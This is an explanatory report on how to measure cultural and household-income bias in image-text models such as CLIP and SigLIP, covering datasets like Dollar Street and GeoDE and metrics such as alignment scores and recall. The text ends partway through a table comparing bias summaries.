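# Cultural and wealth bias in image-text AI models: how to measure it, trace it and reduce it

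## What image-text models do and the forms the bias takes

Image-text models are AI models trained on images paired with text. Some label photographs, some answer questions about them and some generate new images. Researchers have repeatedly found that these models handle the homes, objects and customs of rich Western countries better than those of poor and non-Western ones.

The University of Michigan's *Biases in large image-text AI model favor wealthier, Western perspectives*, an article publicising a 2023 study, illustrates the problem with two photographs labelled "refrigerator". One shows a cylindrical wooden container on a dirt floor. The other shows a built-in electric appliance, open and full of food and drink. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well an image matches a text. For the word "refrigerator", it gave the wooden container 0.20 and the appliance 0.29.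 The article also shows three more "refrigerators": bags of fish hanging from an indoor line (0.21), clay jugs in a cellar (0.19) and a plain white fridge-freezer (0.26). All five pictures come from Dollar Street, a dataset of household photographs from 63 countries, each labelled with the household's monthly income. Across the dataset, scores rose moderately with income.

### How a contrastive model works

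CLIP is a contrastive model, meaning it is trained to place an image and its matching text close together in one numerical space. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the public internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 terms and took up to 20,000 pairs per term. The list of terms started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. The text that came with each picture served as its label, so nobody labelled the pictures by hand.

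Two networks do the work. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. If $x$ and $y$ are the two lists, treated as vectors, their match is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

This is the alignment score, often called the CLIP score. In theory it can range from −1 to 1, but actual scores fall within a narrow range that differs between versions of CLIP. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea, 2023), the study behind the Michigan article, reports average scores for income groups between 0.23 and 0.26 on one version and between 0.32 and 0.36 on another. A score of 0.29 therefore means little unless it is compared with other scores from the same model.

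Training runs in batches of $N$ = 32,768 pairs. The model scores every image in the batch against every text, which makes just over a billion pairings, of which only 32,768 are real. It then adjusts both encoders to raise the scores of the real pairs and lower the rest, by minimising

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

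Here $s_{ij}$ is the alignment score of image $i$ with text $j$, and $\tau$ is a learned "temperature" that sets how heavily small differences in score count. The first term rewards picking the right text for each image, and the second rewards picking the right image for each text. SigLIP, Google's widely used alternative, judges separately whether each image and text match but otherwise works on the same principle.

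The encoders learn which pictures tend to accompany the word "refrigerator", but the training objective doesn't teach them what a refrigerator is for. If web captions containing the word mostly accompany pictures of electric appliances, the encoders will place a picture of a wooden refrigerator far from the word, which is a correct result under that objective.

The same model can also label pictures without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. The user supplies a list of candidate labels and puts each into a sentence such as "A photo of a {label}." The text encoder embeds the sentences, the image encoder embeds the picture, and the model chooses the label whose sentence has the highest alignment score with the picture. Radford and colleagues used this method to reach 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition, without using any of its 1.28 million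 training examples.

A low alignment score does not necessarily produce a wrong label, because zero-shot accuracy also depends on the other labels on the list. The wooden container, which scored 0.20 for "refrigerator", would still get that label if every other label scored lower, but it might well be labelled "barrel" if that were on the list.

### How one encoder's faults can spread

Developers often reuse these encoders in chat models that read images. The most common method, according to *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders* (2026), is to attach a finished encoder such as CLIP or SigLIP to a finished language model through a small connector, although designs without a separate encoder also exist. SigLIP 2, released in 2025, takes the top nine places in the ranking of encoders for chat models in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language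 Models* (2026). In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) tested their encoder inside a chat model, keeping it frozen and training only the language side. The language model in such a set-up depends on the image information that the encoder passes on.

Image generators also depend on CLIP. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) lists DALL-E and Stable Diffusion among the systems that have used it as a component. CLIP is also used to select training data for other models. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) notes that LAION-2B, a widely used public training set of two billion image-caption pairs, was filtered with OpenAI's CLIP, which excluded pictures that CLIP matched poorly with their captions.

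The evidence is mixed on whether an encoder's bias carries over to the models built on it. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) trained question-answering and captioning models on top of 29 versions of CLIP and looked for correlations between the social bias of the encoder and that of the finished model. They found no consistent pattern across 28 comparisons. Their explanation is that the embedding spaces of different CLIPs become more alike once developers adapt them to a frozen language model. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite for image and text search, where the encoder is used without retraining. Both results could hold if retraining weakens the link. But Ramos and colleagues studied attributes such as gender and skin tone, not household income, and their method would miss a bias that all 29 encoders share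 equally and pass on, because it would produce no correlation.

### Four forms of the bias

The refrigerators are an example of lower recognition, in which a model matches a thing with its name less well when the thing comes from a poor or non-Western setting. The recognition gap is the difference in accuracy or recall between groups of images sorted by income or region. Landmarks are a clearer example than refrigerators because nobody disputes their names. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) found that a SigLIP model trained only on English-language pairs labelled Iran's Milad Tower as the CN Tower in Canada. A version trained on pairs in all languages labelled it correctly.

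Association bias is a model's tendency to link a group's images with negative or low-status words, whether or not it recognises what the images show. *Digital divides in scene recognition* (Greene, Josyula and colleagues, 2024) compared CLIP's image embeddings of people's homes with 20 positive words, such as "peace" and "laughter", and 20 negative words, such as "grief" and "stink". The poorer the family, the more strongly CLIP associated its home with the negative words relative to the positive ones.

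Chat models can also fail because they lack the cultural knowledge needed to answer a question about a picture. CulturalVQA, a 2024 test by Nayak and colleagues, has 2,378 image-question pairs from 11 countries. According to *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4V, a strong model at the time, answered between 43% and 72% of the questions correctly, depending on the country.

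Image generators show bias through narrow or poor depiction. *GeoDiv* (2026) measures how much generated pictures of a country vary in affluence and in state of repair, and finds low average scores of 0.36 for affluence and 0.38 for state of repair. Pictures of India and Japan varied least. Overall diversity scores were slightly lower for countries with a higher GDP, though the correlation was weak (about −0.28).

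A model can have one of these faults without another. Tschannen and colleagues filtered SigLIP 2's training data to weaken links between gender and objects or occupations. The older SigLIP matched random objects with "men" rather than "women" more than 85% of the time, 35.5 points above an even split. In SigLIP 2 of the same size, that excess fell to 7.3 points. Yet when the team broke down accuracy on Dollar Street by income, they saw very minor benefits or none, so the income gap stayed about the same. The comparison is indirect because the filtering targeted gender, not poverty.

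Greene and colleagues asked GPT-4V to classify photographs of rooms. It was right for 91% of homes in the most developed countries and 43% in the least developed, but it gave offensive labels such as "slum" to only 3% of the latter. Many of its answers were vague ("room", "dwelling"), which Greene and colleagues attributed to either low confidence or a policy of avoiding offence. An audit that checked only for offensive labels would have missed most of the errors.

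*On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (Bhandari, 2025) describes a test on Taiwanese images in which models such as GPT-4o recognised the foods and festivals well but struggled to reason about them. Across 131 CLIP models, Ghate and colleagues found that those with better general performance often had stronger association biases, although the clearest correlations were for flowers versus insects and musical instruments versus weapons, not groups of people.

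Pouget and colleagues distinguish "cultural diversity" from fairness and from the mitigation of stereotypes. They define it as a model's ability to recognise and interpret material from many geographical, economic and cultural settings. A good result on their tests is therefore evidence about recognition, not about whether the same model puts poor homes closer to the word "stink".

### The pattern before CLIP

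The recognition gap is older than contrastive models. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) used web addresses and surrounding text to trace the origins of pictures in two public datasets that much of computer vision then relied on. They could locate only some of the pictures in each, so the shares are approximate. About 45% of the located ImageNet pictures came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India. They located about two million of the nine million pictures in Open Images. Of these, 32% came from the United States, and six countries in North America and Europe supplied 60%.

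They then asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures that matched given labels and came from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet tended to misread pictures of bridegrooms as chain mail. Oddly, the researchers found that it had relied on the faces rather than the clothes. The test may understate the problem, because search engines also use image classifiers, so pictures of bridegrooms that no classifier could recognise would have been harder to find.

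Two years later, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) also examined income in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* They ran photographs from an earlier version of Dollar Street, covering 264 homes in 54 countries, through the commercial recognition services of Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, and one model trained on public data. Human annotators judged whether any of a system's top five guesses fitted the photograph's label. Averaged over the six systems, accuracy was about 10% lower for households living on less than $50 a month than for those above $3,500, and roughly 15 to 20 points lower for Somalia or Burkina Faso than for the United States. All the annotators lived in the United States, which may have affected their judgements, though DeVries and colleagues thought the effect was very small.

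All six systems classified soap from a Nepalese home as food, and most classified spices in a Philippine kitchen as bottles or drinks. DeVries and colleagues attributed such errors to differences in how objects look and where they appear, for example a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom. They also blamed the use of English search terms to collect training images, since searching for "wedding" in Hindi returns visibly different photographs. CLIP was trained on web captions instead of hand-made labels, but the list of search terms used to collect its data started from English Wikipedia.

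### What can stand in for culture

Researchers can't measure culture directly, so they sort people and pictures by a proxy such as language or geography. *CultureMINE* (2026), a survey of work on language models, found that 72.8% of papers used language as the proxy, 22.2% used geography and 5% used something else. Image tests use similar proxies. CVQA, a widely used set of questions about pictures, divides its questions into 39 country-language pairs, according to *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025).

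The case against using countries as proxies for culture comes from anthropology. In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined 20 benchmarks, mostly of text, and argue that borders are political products that hide ethnic, linguistic and religious differences. One benchmark puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. They would still keep the nation as one layer among several. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) similarly calls such proxies "partial windows". Treating countries as partial evidence seems sensible for an audit. A gap between Nigeria and France is a real finding about the pictures tested, but it is a poor basis for claims about Yoruba or Breton culture.

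"Western" is an even less precise term. Six Western countries supplied 60% of the Open Images pictures whose country of origin Shankar and colleagues could identify, and the other 40% came from the rest of the West and all non-Western countries. Japan is rich but not Western, so its group depends on whether a study divides countries by wealth or into Western and non-Western.

Income is arguably a better predictor than country of how accurately models recognize household objects. Dollar Street's creators argue that homes differ more by income than by country, and DeVries and colleagues found signs that income itself affects accuracy. When Greene and colleagues tested GPT-4V, a country's level of development did not significantly predict accuracy after they controlled for family income, although both factors predicted accuracy for older networks. But income cannot explain other errors, such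 as a classifier labeling a bridegroom as chain mail or mistaking a tower in Iran for one in Canada.

Researchers also dispute Dollar Street's labels. DeVries and colleagues had already noticed that the dataset names some things by their use, so that a "refrigerator" may be a pot for keeping things cool. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) object that it groups clay pots, cooler boxes and refrigerators under one Western label. Using GPT-4o to compare labels with the objects in the pictures, they found a mismatch in 38% of cases on average. By that reasoning, the wooden container in the Michigan article is a different object with the same function, and its low score is partly due to the label. The 2023 study acknowledges that CLIP could be expected to do poorly on such pictures. The newer paper proposes labelling objects by function, so that both photographs would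 correctly match a description such as "object that keeps food cool".

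## Choosing test images with known places and incomes

To measure a recognition gap, an auditor needs pictures with accurate labels, or correct answers will count as errors. The auditor also has to know where each picture comes from and the household's income. Every group needs pictures of the same kinds of object, because comparing African stoves with European bicycles would mostly measure the difference between stoves and bicycles.

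Web photographs rarely come with income data, and people tend to post pictures of unusual things rather than everyday objects such as dustbins. Auditors therefore rely on a few specialised image collections. Pouget and colleagues used five in their study of SigLIP: Dollar Street, GeoDE, GLDv2, MaRVL and XM3600. Only Dollar Street records income.

### What Dollar Street contains

Gapminder, a Swedish foundation, began sending photographers into homes in 2014. *The Dollar Street Dataset* (Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues, 2022) turned their photographs into a machine-learning dataset of 38,479 images from 404 homes in 63 countries. A photographer spent up to a day in each home photographing a list of everyday things, such as the family's toothbrushes and favourite shoes. Families received no payment, so that nobody could buy access. Some families had no internet connection, so their homes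 are unlikely to appear in data collected from the web.

The items on the list are called topics. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues count 289, and Nwatu and colleagues count 291. One picture can have several topics. For example, if a family cleans its teeth by hand, a photograph of a hand may be labelled both "hand palm" and "toothbrush". Some researchers dispute this kind of label.

Nwatu and colleagues left out 19 topics as too subjective, including "most loved item" and "things I wish I had", as DeVries and colleagues had done. For example, when households picture their next big purchase, one shows a couch and another a cow. A model that labels the cow "cow" has recognised it, so scoring that answer as an error wouldn't measure recognition. The 19 don't include "visit", the most common topic, which covers 3,366 general pictures of the homes. An auditor would be wise to drop that too.

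The remaining topics vary greatly in size. Only 199 have pictures from all four of the income groups that Nwatu and colleagues used, so a like-for-like comparison across those groups can use only those topics.

The number of images also makes the dataset look more precise than it is. Each home supplied about 95 pictures on average, which share the same lighting, furniture and usually photographer. The number of homes (404) is therefore a better guide than the number of images (38,479) to how far a result might be due to chance.

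### What the income figure means

Recorded incomes run from $26.99 to $19,671 a month. Each is an estimate of consumption per adult, including the value of goods the family produces for itself, such as rice it grows.

According to Gapminder's *How the Household's Incomes on Dollar Street are calculated*, the family reports its income to the photographer. Gapminder divides the total by the household's number of "adult equivalents", counting 1 for the head of the household, 0.5 for each further adult and 0.3 for each child. A couple with one child counts as 1.8 adults, so if they consume $900 a month, their figure is $500. Gapminder also adjusts for purchasing power, using price data from 2011, so that a dollar represents roughly the same amount of goods in every country.

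Gapminder warns that a family's true income could easily be 25% higher or lower than its estimate, and that its estimates for poor families are even less accurate. It also uses possessions visible in the photographs to correct some reported incomes that look wrong. A family with a car, for example, can't appear below $240. This makes the method slightly circular, because an auditor then sorts the pictures by incomes that the pictures helped to set.

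Auditors can group the incomes in two main ways. Nwatu and colleagues mostly used quartiles, which put about 9,600 images in each group:

| Quartile | Monthly income |
|---|---|
| Poor | $27–195 |
| Lower-middle | $195–685 |
| Upper-middle | $694–1,998 |
| Rich | $2,001–19,671 |

Groups of equal size give equally precise averages, as far as sample size affects precision. But the groups are quarters of the dataset's images rather than of the world's population, and their boundaries would move if Gapminder added more homes. The "rich" group also combines households whose incomes differ almost tenfold.

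The alternative is to use fixed ranges whose upper limits double: up to $100, $100–200, $200–400 and so on. Their boundaries don't change with the data, and they show differences within the top and bottom quartiles. But few images fall into the highest ranges. Gaviria Rojas and colleagues count 5,908 images at or below $100 but only 841 between $6,400 and $12,800, and 117 above that. An auditor who uses fixed ranges should probably merge the top three ranges.

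Neither method removes the uncertainty in the incomes. A home recorded at $200 might have an income of $150 or $250, which are on opposite sides of the first quartile boundary. Random errors like this usually make a gap between groups look smaller than it is.

### Uneven coverage

India supplies 4,704 images and Canada 45, with a median of 407 per country. Colombia has 2,322, more than the United States or China. All of Canada's pictures come from a single household, so a "Canadian" result describes one family's belongings. Even if the 45 pictures were independent, an accuracy of 50% on them would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Somalia has 52 images, so its margin would be almost as large.

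Dollar Street has 17,080 images from Asia, 7,702 from the Americas, 7,516 from Africa and 6,181 from Europe. A summary table in the dataset's paper swaps the figures for Asia and the Americas, but the country counts confirm the figures given here. The dataset has no images from Australia or New Zealand. Regional boundaries also differ between datasets. For example, Dollar Street counts Turkey as part of Europe, while GeoDE places it in West Asia. An auditor comparing the two should regroup the countries first.

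### What is lost in translation to ImageNet

Older classifiers can only choose among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so Gaviria Rojas and colleagues matched 96 of Dollar Street's topics to ImageNet categories. That left 21,536 images, 56% of the total. Pouget and colleagues used the same subset for SigLIP.

The change in the labels matters more than the loss of images. *Dollar Street Dataset NeurIPS 2022 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Submission Supplementary Materials* (2022) lists all the matches. "Washing clothes/cleaning" becomes "washing machine", and "doing dishes" becomes "dishwasher". If a family washes its clothes in a basin, a model that correctly identifies the basin is marked wrong. Families without the machines are mostly poor, so these matches alone create part of an income gap. Other matches are odd and could hurt accuracy at any income: "ceiling" becomes "tile roof", "medication"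 becomes "medicine cabinet", and six different lighting topics all become "table lamp".

Gaviria Rojas and colleagues tested seven ImageNet classifiers this way, counting an answer as correct if it was among a model's top five guesses. Average accuracy was 18.0% for the poorest quartile and 57.4% for the richest. Some of that difference must come from the matching, but nobody can tell how much from the averages alone.

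Contrastive models can use any labels, so Nwatu and colleagues gave CLIP the original topic names. Anyone auditing such a model should do the same unless they want to compare it with older classifiers.

### When a region gap is really an income gap

In Dollar Street, region and income overlap heavily. Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, sorted images into three income bands and counted them by region:

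| Region | Low income | Medium income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,141 | 1,443 | 280 |
| Asia | 1,362 | 8,673 | 1,424 |
| Europe | 0 | 1,443 | 1,455 |
| The Americas | 339 | 2,093 | 1,223 |

More than half of the African images show low-income homes, and none of the European ones do. Comparing Africa with Europe therefore also compares poorer homes with richer ones.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that a model recognises 40% of objects in poor homes and 80% in rich homes, wherever the homes are. An auditor tests it on 100 pictures from each of two regions:

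| | Poor homes | Rich homes | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 32 of 80 correct | 16 of 20 correct | 48% |
| Region B | 8 of 20 correct | 64 of 80 correct | 72% |

The model's overall scores for the two regions differ by 24 points entirely because the regions have different mixes of incomes. Its score for images of poor homes is the same in both regions, as is its score for images of rich homes.

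With real data, an auditor can split a regional gap into two parts. Let $w_{Ai}$ be the share of Region A's images that fall into income band $i$, and $p_{Ai}$ the model's accuracy on them, with $w_{Bi}$ and $p_{Bi}$ the same for Region B. Then the gap is

$$\sum_i (w_{Bi}-w_{Ai})\,\frac{p_{Ai}+p_{Bi}}{2}\;+\;\sum_i \frac{w_{Ai}+w_{Bi}}{2}\,(p_{Bi}-p_{Ai})$$

The first sum is the part due to the mix of incomes. The second is the part that remains between homes in the same income band. In the example, the first is 24 points and the second is zero.

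The calculation can't be done for Africa and Europe because Dollar Street has no accuracy figure for low-income European homes. The distortion could be large. If a model scored 40%, 60% and 80% on the three income bands in every region, it would still average about 50% for Africa and 70% for Europe with the real image counts.

The safest regional comparison uses the medium-income band, which has more than 1,400 images from each region. Even within that band, European households may have higher incomes than African ones. Region can also distort income comparisons. Africa supplies 56% of the low-income images, so an apparent income gap may partly reflect how well a model performs on images from Africa.

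### GeoDE: the same objects in six regions

Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) designed the *GeoDE* dataset for comparing regions. They commissioned photographs from more than 4,500 people through Appen, a crowdsourcing company, at $1.08 per image. The dataset has 61,940 images of 40 kinds of object, spread roughly evenly over Africa, the Americas, East Asia, Europe, Southeast Asia and West Asia. Appen staff checked every image by hand. Contributors sent too few photographs of stoves until the researchers defined a stove as any cooking surface.

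GeoDE's images of each region come mainly from three or four countries. Those for the Americas are mainly from Argentina, Colombia and Mexico, so GeoDE can't be used to test how well a model does on US or Canadian homes. Those for Africa are mainly from Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa. India, the largest contributor to Dollar Street, is in none of the six regions.

GeoDE has no income labels, so an auditor can't split its regional gaps as above. Contributors also needed a device that could run Appen's app, which probably excluded the poorest households.

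The instructions called for new, well-lit photographs of a single unobstructed object that filled at least a quarter of the frame. This makes the regions easier to compare, but it removes the dim light and obstructions that Gustafson and colleagues linked to CLIP's errors on low-income homes. On the other hand, Ramaswamy and colleagues chose objects that seemed likely to look different around the world. A gap on GeoDE is therefore not an estimate of the gap for household objects in general.

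Recent models also score so high on GeoDE that there is little room for improvement. CLIP averaged 82.8% in the original test, while the SigLIP models that Pouget and colleagues trained reached about 92% to 93%. A change in training data that raised their accuracy on landmarks by 5.6 points raised it on GeoDE by only 1 point. Results for individual objects are more informative than the average because CLIP did much worse on some of them, recognising 37.3% of dustbins and 54.1% of medicines.

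### Landmarks, local concepts and captions

GLDv2, the second version of the Google Landmarks Dataset, tests whether a model can recognize particular places. The full collection has over 5 million images of more than 200,000 landmarks, according to *Two-stage Discriminative Re-ranking for Large-scale Landmark Retrieval* (2020), and its training images came from the web without cleaning. One label can cover the outside of a building and the paintings inside it, as *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (2020) points out. Pouget and colleagues used a much smaller, geographically diverse set of 1,542 images showing 884 landmarks in 84 countries.

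Landmarks have fixed locations and undisputed names, but no landmark exists in two regions, so the auditor can't compare how a model handles the same object in different places. A model may do badly on a country's landmarks because few people photograph them, yet still recognise kitchens there. The small set also has fewer than two pictures per landmark and about 18 per country, which is too few to support results for single countries.

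The MaRVL dataset samples cultures by language. To build it, Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues (2021), in *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures*, asked five native speakers each of Indonesian, Mandarin Chinese, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish to name things that are common in their culture, and kept those that at least two people chose. Other native speakers then found 5,464 pictures of these things on the web. About a fifth of the concepts have no entry in WordNet, the English word database from which ImageNet took its categories. *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025) contrasts this approach with datasets translated from English.

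MaRVL's original task was to judge whether a sentence about two pictures is true, but auditors of contrastive models can use its concept names as labels for single pictures. Speakers of each language chose their own concepts, so the lists differ. If a model scores lower on Tamil than on Turkish, the Tamil concepts may simply be harder. MaRVL also has no Western comparison group and no income data, and a language such as Swahili doesn't identify a country.

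XM3600 is the weakest of the five as a test of culture. To build it, Thapliyal, Pont-Tuset and colleagues (*Crossmodal-3600*, 2022) picked 100 photographs from Open Images for each of 36 languages, using GPS coordinates to find places where people speak the language. Annotators then described all 3,600 pictures in every language. The location matching sometimes failed. All 100 "Hindi" pictures could come from anywhere in the world, because the selection program had already assigned the Indian ones to Bengali and Telugu. For Persian, 14 pictures were matched only to the right continent.

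Pouget and colleagues looked through XM3600 and concluded that tourists had probably taken most of the non-Western pictures. Of the pictures from the Arab world, 12% were of cars. Models trained on English-only data and models trained on worldwide data matched the pictures with English captions equally well, though their results differed on the other four datasets. XM3600 is useful for testing whether a model handles many languages, but a good score on it is poor evidence that the model knows how people live where those languages are spoken.

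It did separate the models in a different test, the geo-localisation probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict from a model's embeddings where a picture was taken. Which dataset to use thus depends on the question:

| Audit question | Dataset | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Does accuracy fall with household income? | Dollar Street, with its own topic names and without the subjective topics | 404 homes; incomes may be off by 25% or more |
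| Do regions differ when incomes are similar? | Dollar Street, medium-income homes | Incomes still vary within the band; no low-income homes in Europe |
| Does a model recognise the same objects in different regions? | GeoDE | No incomes; few or no pictures from the United States or India; recent models score above 90% |
| Does a model know landmarks outside the West? | GLDv2, the 1,542-image set | Fame varies between landmarks; about 18 images per country |
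| Does a model recognise things that local people consider common? | MaRVL | Different concepts for each language; no Western group |
| Can a model match pictures with captions in many languages? | XM3600 | Many tourist-style pictures; Hindi set not tied to India |
| Do a model's embeddings carry information about place? | GeoDE, Dollar Street or XM3600, with a geo-localisation probe | Predicting a picture's origin doesn't require naming what it shows |

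## Measuring how recognition changes with income and region

An auditor can measure a contrastive model's recognition gap in several ways, all from one set of embeddings. As in zero-shot classification, the auditor turns each topic name into a sentence, then embeds every sentence and every picture once. This produces a table of alignment scores, one for each pair of picture and topic. The measures compare different scores from this table, and they can give different results for the same model.

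### Mean alignment score

The simplest measure is the average score that a group's pictures get with their own topics. For an income group $g$ with $n_g$ pictures,

$$\bar s_g=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}s(x_i,t_i)$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of picture $i$ and $t_i$ that of its topic sentence. The 2023 study by Nwatu and colleagues calculated this on Dollar Street for three versions of CLIP. ViT-B/32 is the smallest and ViT-G/14 the largest:

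| Income quartile | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-G/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.233 | 0.259 | 0.321 |
| Lower-middle | 0.250 | 0.282 | 0.350 |
| Upper-middle | 0.257 | 0.295 | 0.363 |
| Rich | 0.256 | 0.295 | 0.363 |

In all three versions, CLIP's average score rises with income up to the upper-middle quartile and then levels off, so scores differ more between poor homes and the rest than between comfortable homes and rich ones.

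Nwatu and colleagues also ranked the pictures by income and by ViT-B/32 score, and found a correlation of 0.35 between the two rankings (Spearman's coefficient, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order). They call this a moderate association. Squaring the coefficient shows that income accounts for roughly 12% of the variation in the score ranking. But the pattern is clear in the lowest income range, where about 75% of the pictures scored below 0.25.

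The mean score depends only on how closely each image matches the right label, so it can be high even when another label matches better. Suppose a photo of a stove in a poor home scores 0.23 for "stove" and no more than 0.19 for any other label, while a photo of a stove in a rich home scores 0.27 for "stove" and 0.28 for "oven". The photo from the rich home has the higher score for "stove", but CLIP would label only the photo from the poor home correctly.

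A picture can also score high by matching only one word of the label. Nwatu and colleagues found that pictures for the topic "get water" scored relatively well if they showed a lake or a puddle, whether or not anyone was fetching water from it. Some topics also score higher than others for everyone, so a difference in the mix of topics between income groups can look like an income gap. An auditor can prevent this by averaging within each topic first, using only the 199 topics that have pictures from all four income quartiles.

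### Why raw scores from two models are not comparable

ViT-G/14 gives poor homes an average of 0.321, well above the 0.256 that ViT-B/32 gives rich ones. That doesn't mean that ViT-G/14 recognises a poor family's belongings better than ViT-B/32 recognises a rich family's, because CLIP's training objective doesn't fix the scale of the scores. Take any model, replace every score $s$ with $as+b$ (where $a$ is positive) and replace the temperature $\tau$ with $a\tau$. The fraction inside the loss stays the same:

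$$\frac{e^{(as_{ii}+b)/a\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(as_{ij}+b)/a\tau}}=\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

The factor $e^{b/a\tau}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Two models could therefore make identical choices even if one model's scores lie between 0.1 and 0.3 and the other's between 0.3 and 0.4.

Gaps between rich and poor can't be compared directly across models either, because each model's scores are in different units. The gap is 0.023 on ViT-B/32 and 0.042 on ViT-G/14, but this doesn't show that the larger model is nearly twice as biased. Dividing the poor score by the rich one doesn't help, because $b$ moves the zero point. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of that model's own scores removes both $a$ and $b$, which allows a rough comparison.

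Fixed cut-offs are just as unreliable. The LAION team chose 0.30 as the score above which a text counts as relevant to an image, based on human judgements of examples. The average picture scores below 0.30 in every income quartile on ViT-B/32, but above it in every quartile on ViT-G/14.

### Recall among the top N pictures

Recall measures whether a search for a topic finds the pictures that show it. If $N$ pictures in the dataset have the topic $T$, the auditor ranks all the dataset's pictures by their score for $T$ and keeps the top $N$. Recall for group $g$ is the share of its pictures of $T$ that made the cut:

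$$R_{T,g}=\frac{|\,\text{top }N\text{ for }T\;\cap\;T_g\,|}{|T_g|}$$

Here $T_g$ is the set of pictures in group $g$ that have the topic. Over the whole dataset, the search returns as many pictures as have the topic, so precision (the share of returned pictures that are right) equals recall. Researchers in information retrieval call this shared value R-precision. Precision and recall can differ within a single income group.

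Recall depends only on the order of the scores, not their scale, so an auditor can compare it between models. Nwatu and colleagues found that the search using ViT-B/32 missed 86.5% of the poor quartile's pictures, and that the share missed fell as income rose. Of the 199 topics with pictures from every quartile, 137 (68.8%) showed a similar pattern. For toothbrushes, recall was 17.0% in the poor quartile, 37.3% and 65.5% in the middle two, and 64.4% in the rich one. For wall clocks, it rose from 36.0% to 89.4%. A minority of topics had the highest recall in the poorest homes.

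The country with the highest recall scored up to 40% above the country with the lowest. Seven of the ten countries with the lowest recall were African countries with low average incomes. The ten with the highest recall were in the Americas, Europe and Asia, and all but Guatemala had high average incomes. These incomes are averages for the households in Dollar Street, not national averages.

The overall pattern is probably sound, but countries with few homes in the dataset are likely to rank near the top or bottom by chance. The ranking also mixes the effects of location and income.

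### How pooled ranking can create a gap

This kind of recall puts rich and poor homes into one ranking. If a model gives all pictures of poor homes somewhat lower scores, whatever they show, poor homes will lose places in the top $N$ even if the model separates the objects in them perfectly. Invented numbers for a search for "stove" show how:

| Pictures | Number | Score for "stove" |
|---|---|---|
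| Stoves in rich homes | 10 | 0.29 to 0.31 |
| Other kitchen objects in rich homes | 6 | 0.27 to 0.28 |
| Stoves in poor homes | 10 | 0.24 to 0.26 |
| Everything else in rich homes | 84 | below 0.23 |
| Everything else in poor homes | 90 | below 0.22 |

Within each income group, every stove ranks above every other object. There are 20 stoves in all, so the auditor keeps the top 20 pictures across both groups: the 10 stoves from rich homes, the 6 other kitchen objects from rich homes, and only 4 of the 10 stoves from poor homes. Recall is 100% for the rich homes and 40% for the poor homes. Precision is higher for the poor homes, where all 4 of the returned pictures show stoves, than for the rich homes, where 10 of the 16 do.

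Whether this matters depends on how people use the model. Someone who searches a mixed photo library for stoves will miss most of the poor families' stoves. But the result is not evidence that the model confuses stoves with other things in poor homes.

An auditor can tell the two faults apart by repeating the search within each group, keeping as many top-ranked pictures as the group has pictures of stoves. In the example, recall is then 100% for both groups. This comparison is fair only if the groups have the same proportion of stove pictures, because a random ranking would find half of them in a group where they make up half the pictures, but only 5% in a group where they make up 5%.

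Nwatu and colleagues reported the pooled version. Poor homes also had lower average scores on all three encoders. This general shift may explain part of the 86.5%, but the published figures don't show how much.

Missing labels also distort the results. Dollar Street's labels follow the list of things that photographers had to photograph, so a picture labelled only "kitchen" may also show a stove. If a search for stoves returns this picture, the auditor counts it as a mistake, and it takes a place in the results that a picture labelled "stove" could have had.

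### Turning group scores into one number

Toilet paper is among the topics with the largest differences in the 2023 study. Recall was 7.3% in the poor quartile, 36.7% in the lower-middle, 69.9% in the upper-middle and 86.5% in the rich. (The last figure matches the share of the poor quartile's pictures that the search missed over all topics, but only by coincidence.)

An auditor can express this gap as a difference, as a ratio or as the score of the worst-off group. The choice makes little difference when describing one model, because 7.3% against 86.5% is terrible on any scale. It matters when comparing models. The table sets CLIP's results beside those of two invented models:

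| Recall for "toilet paper" | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Invented model A | Invented model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor quartile | 7.3% | 15% | 5% |
| Rich quartile | 86.5% | 96% | 5% |
| Difference | 79.2 points | 81 points | 0 points |
| Ratio, poor to rich | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
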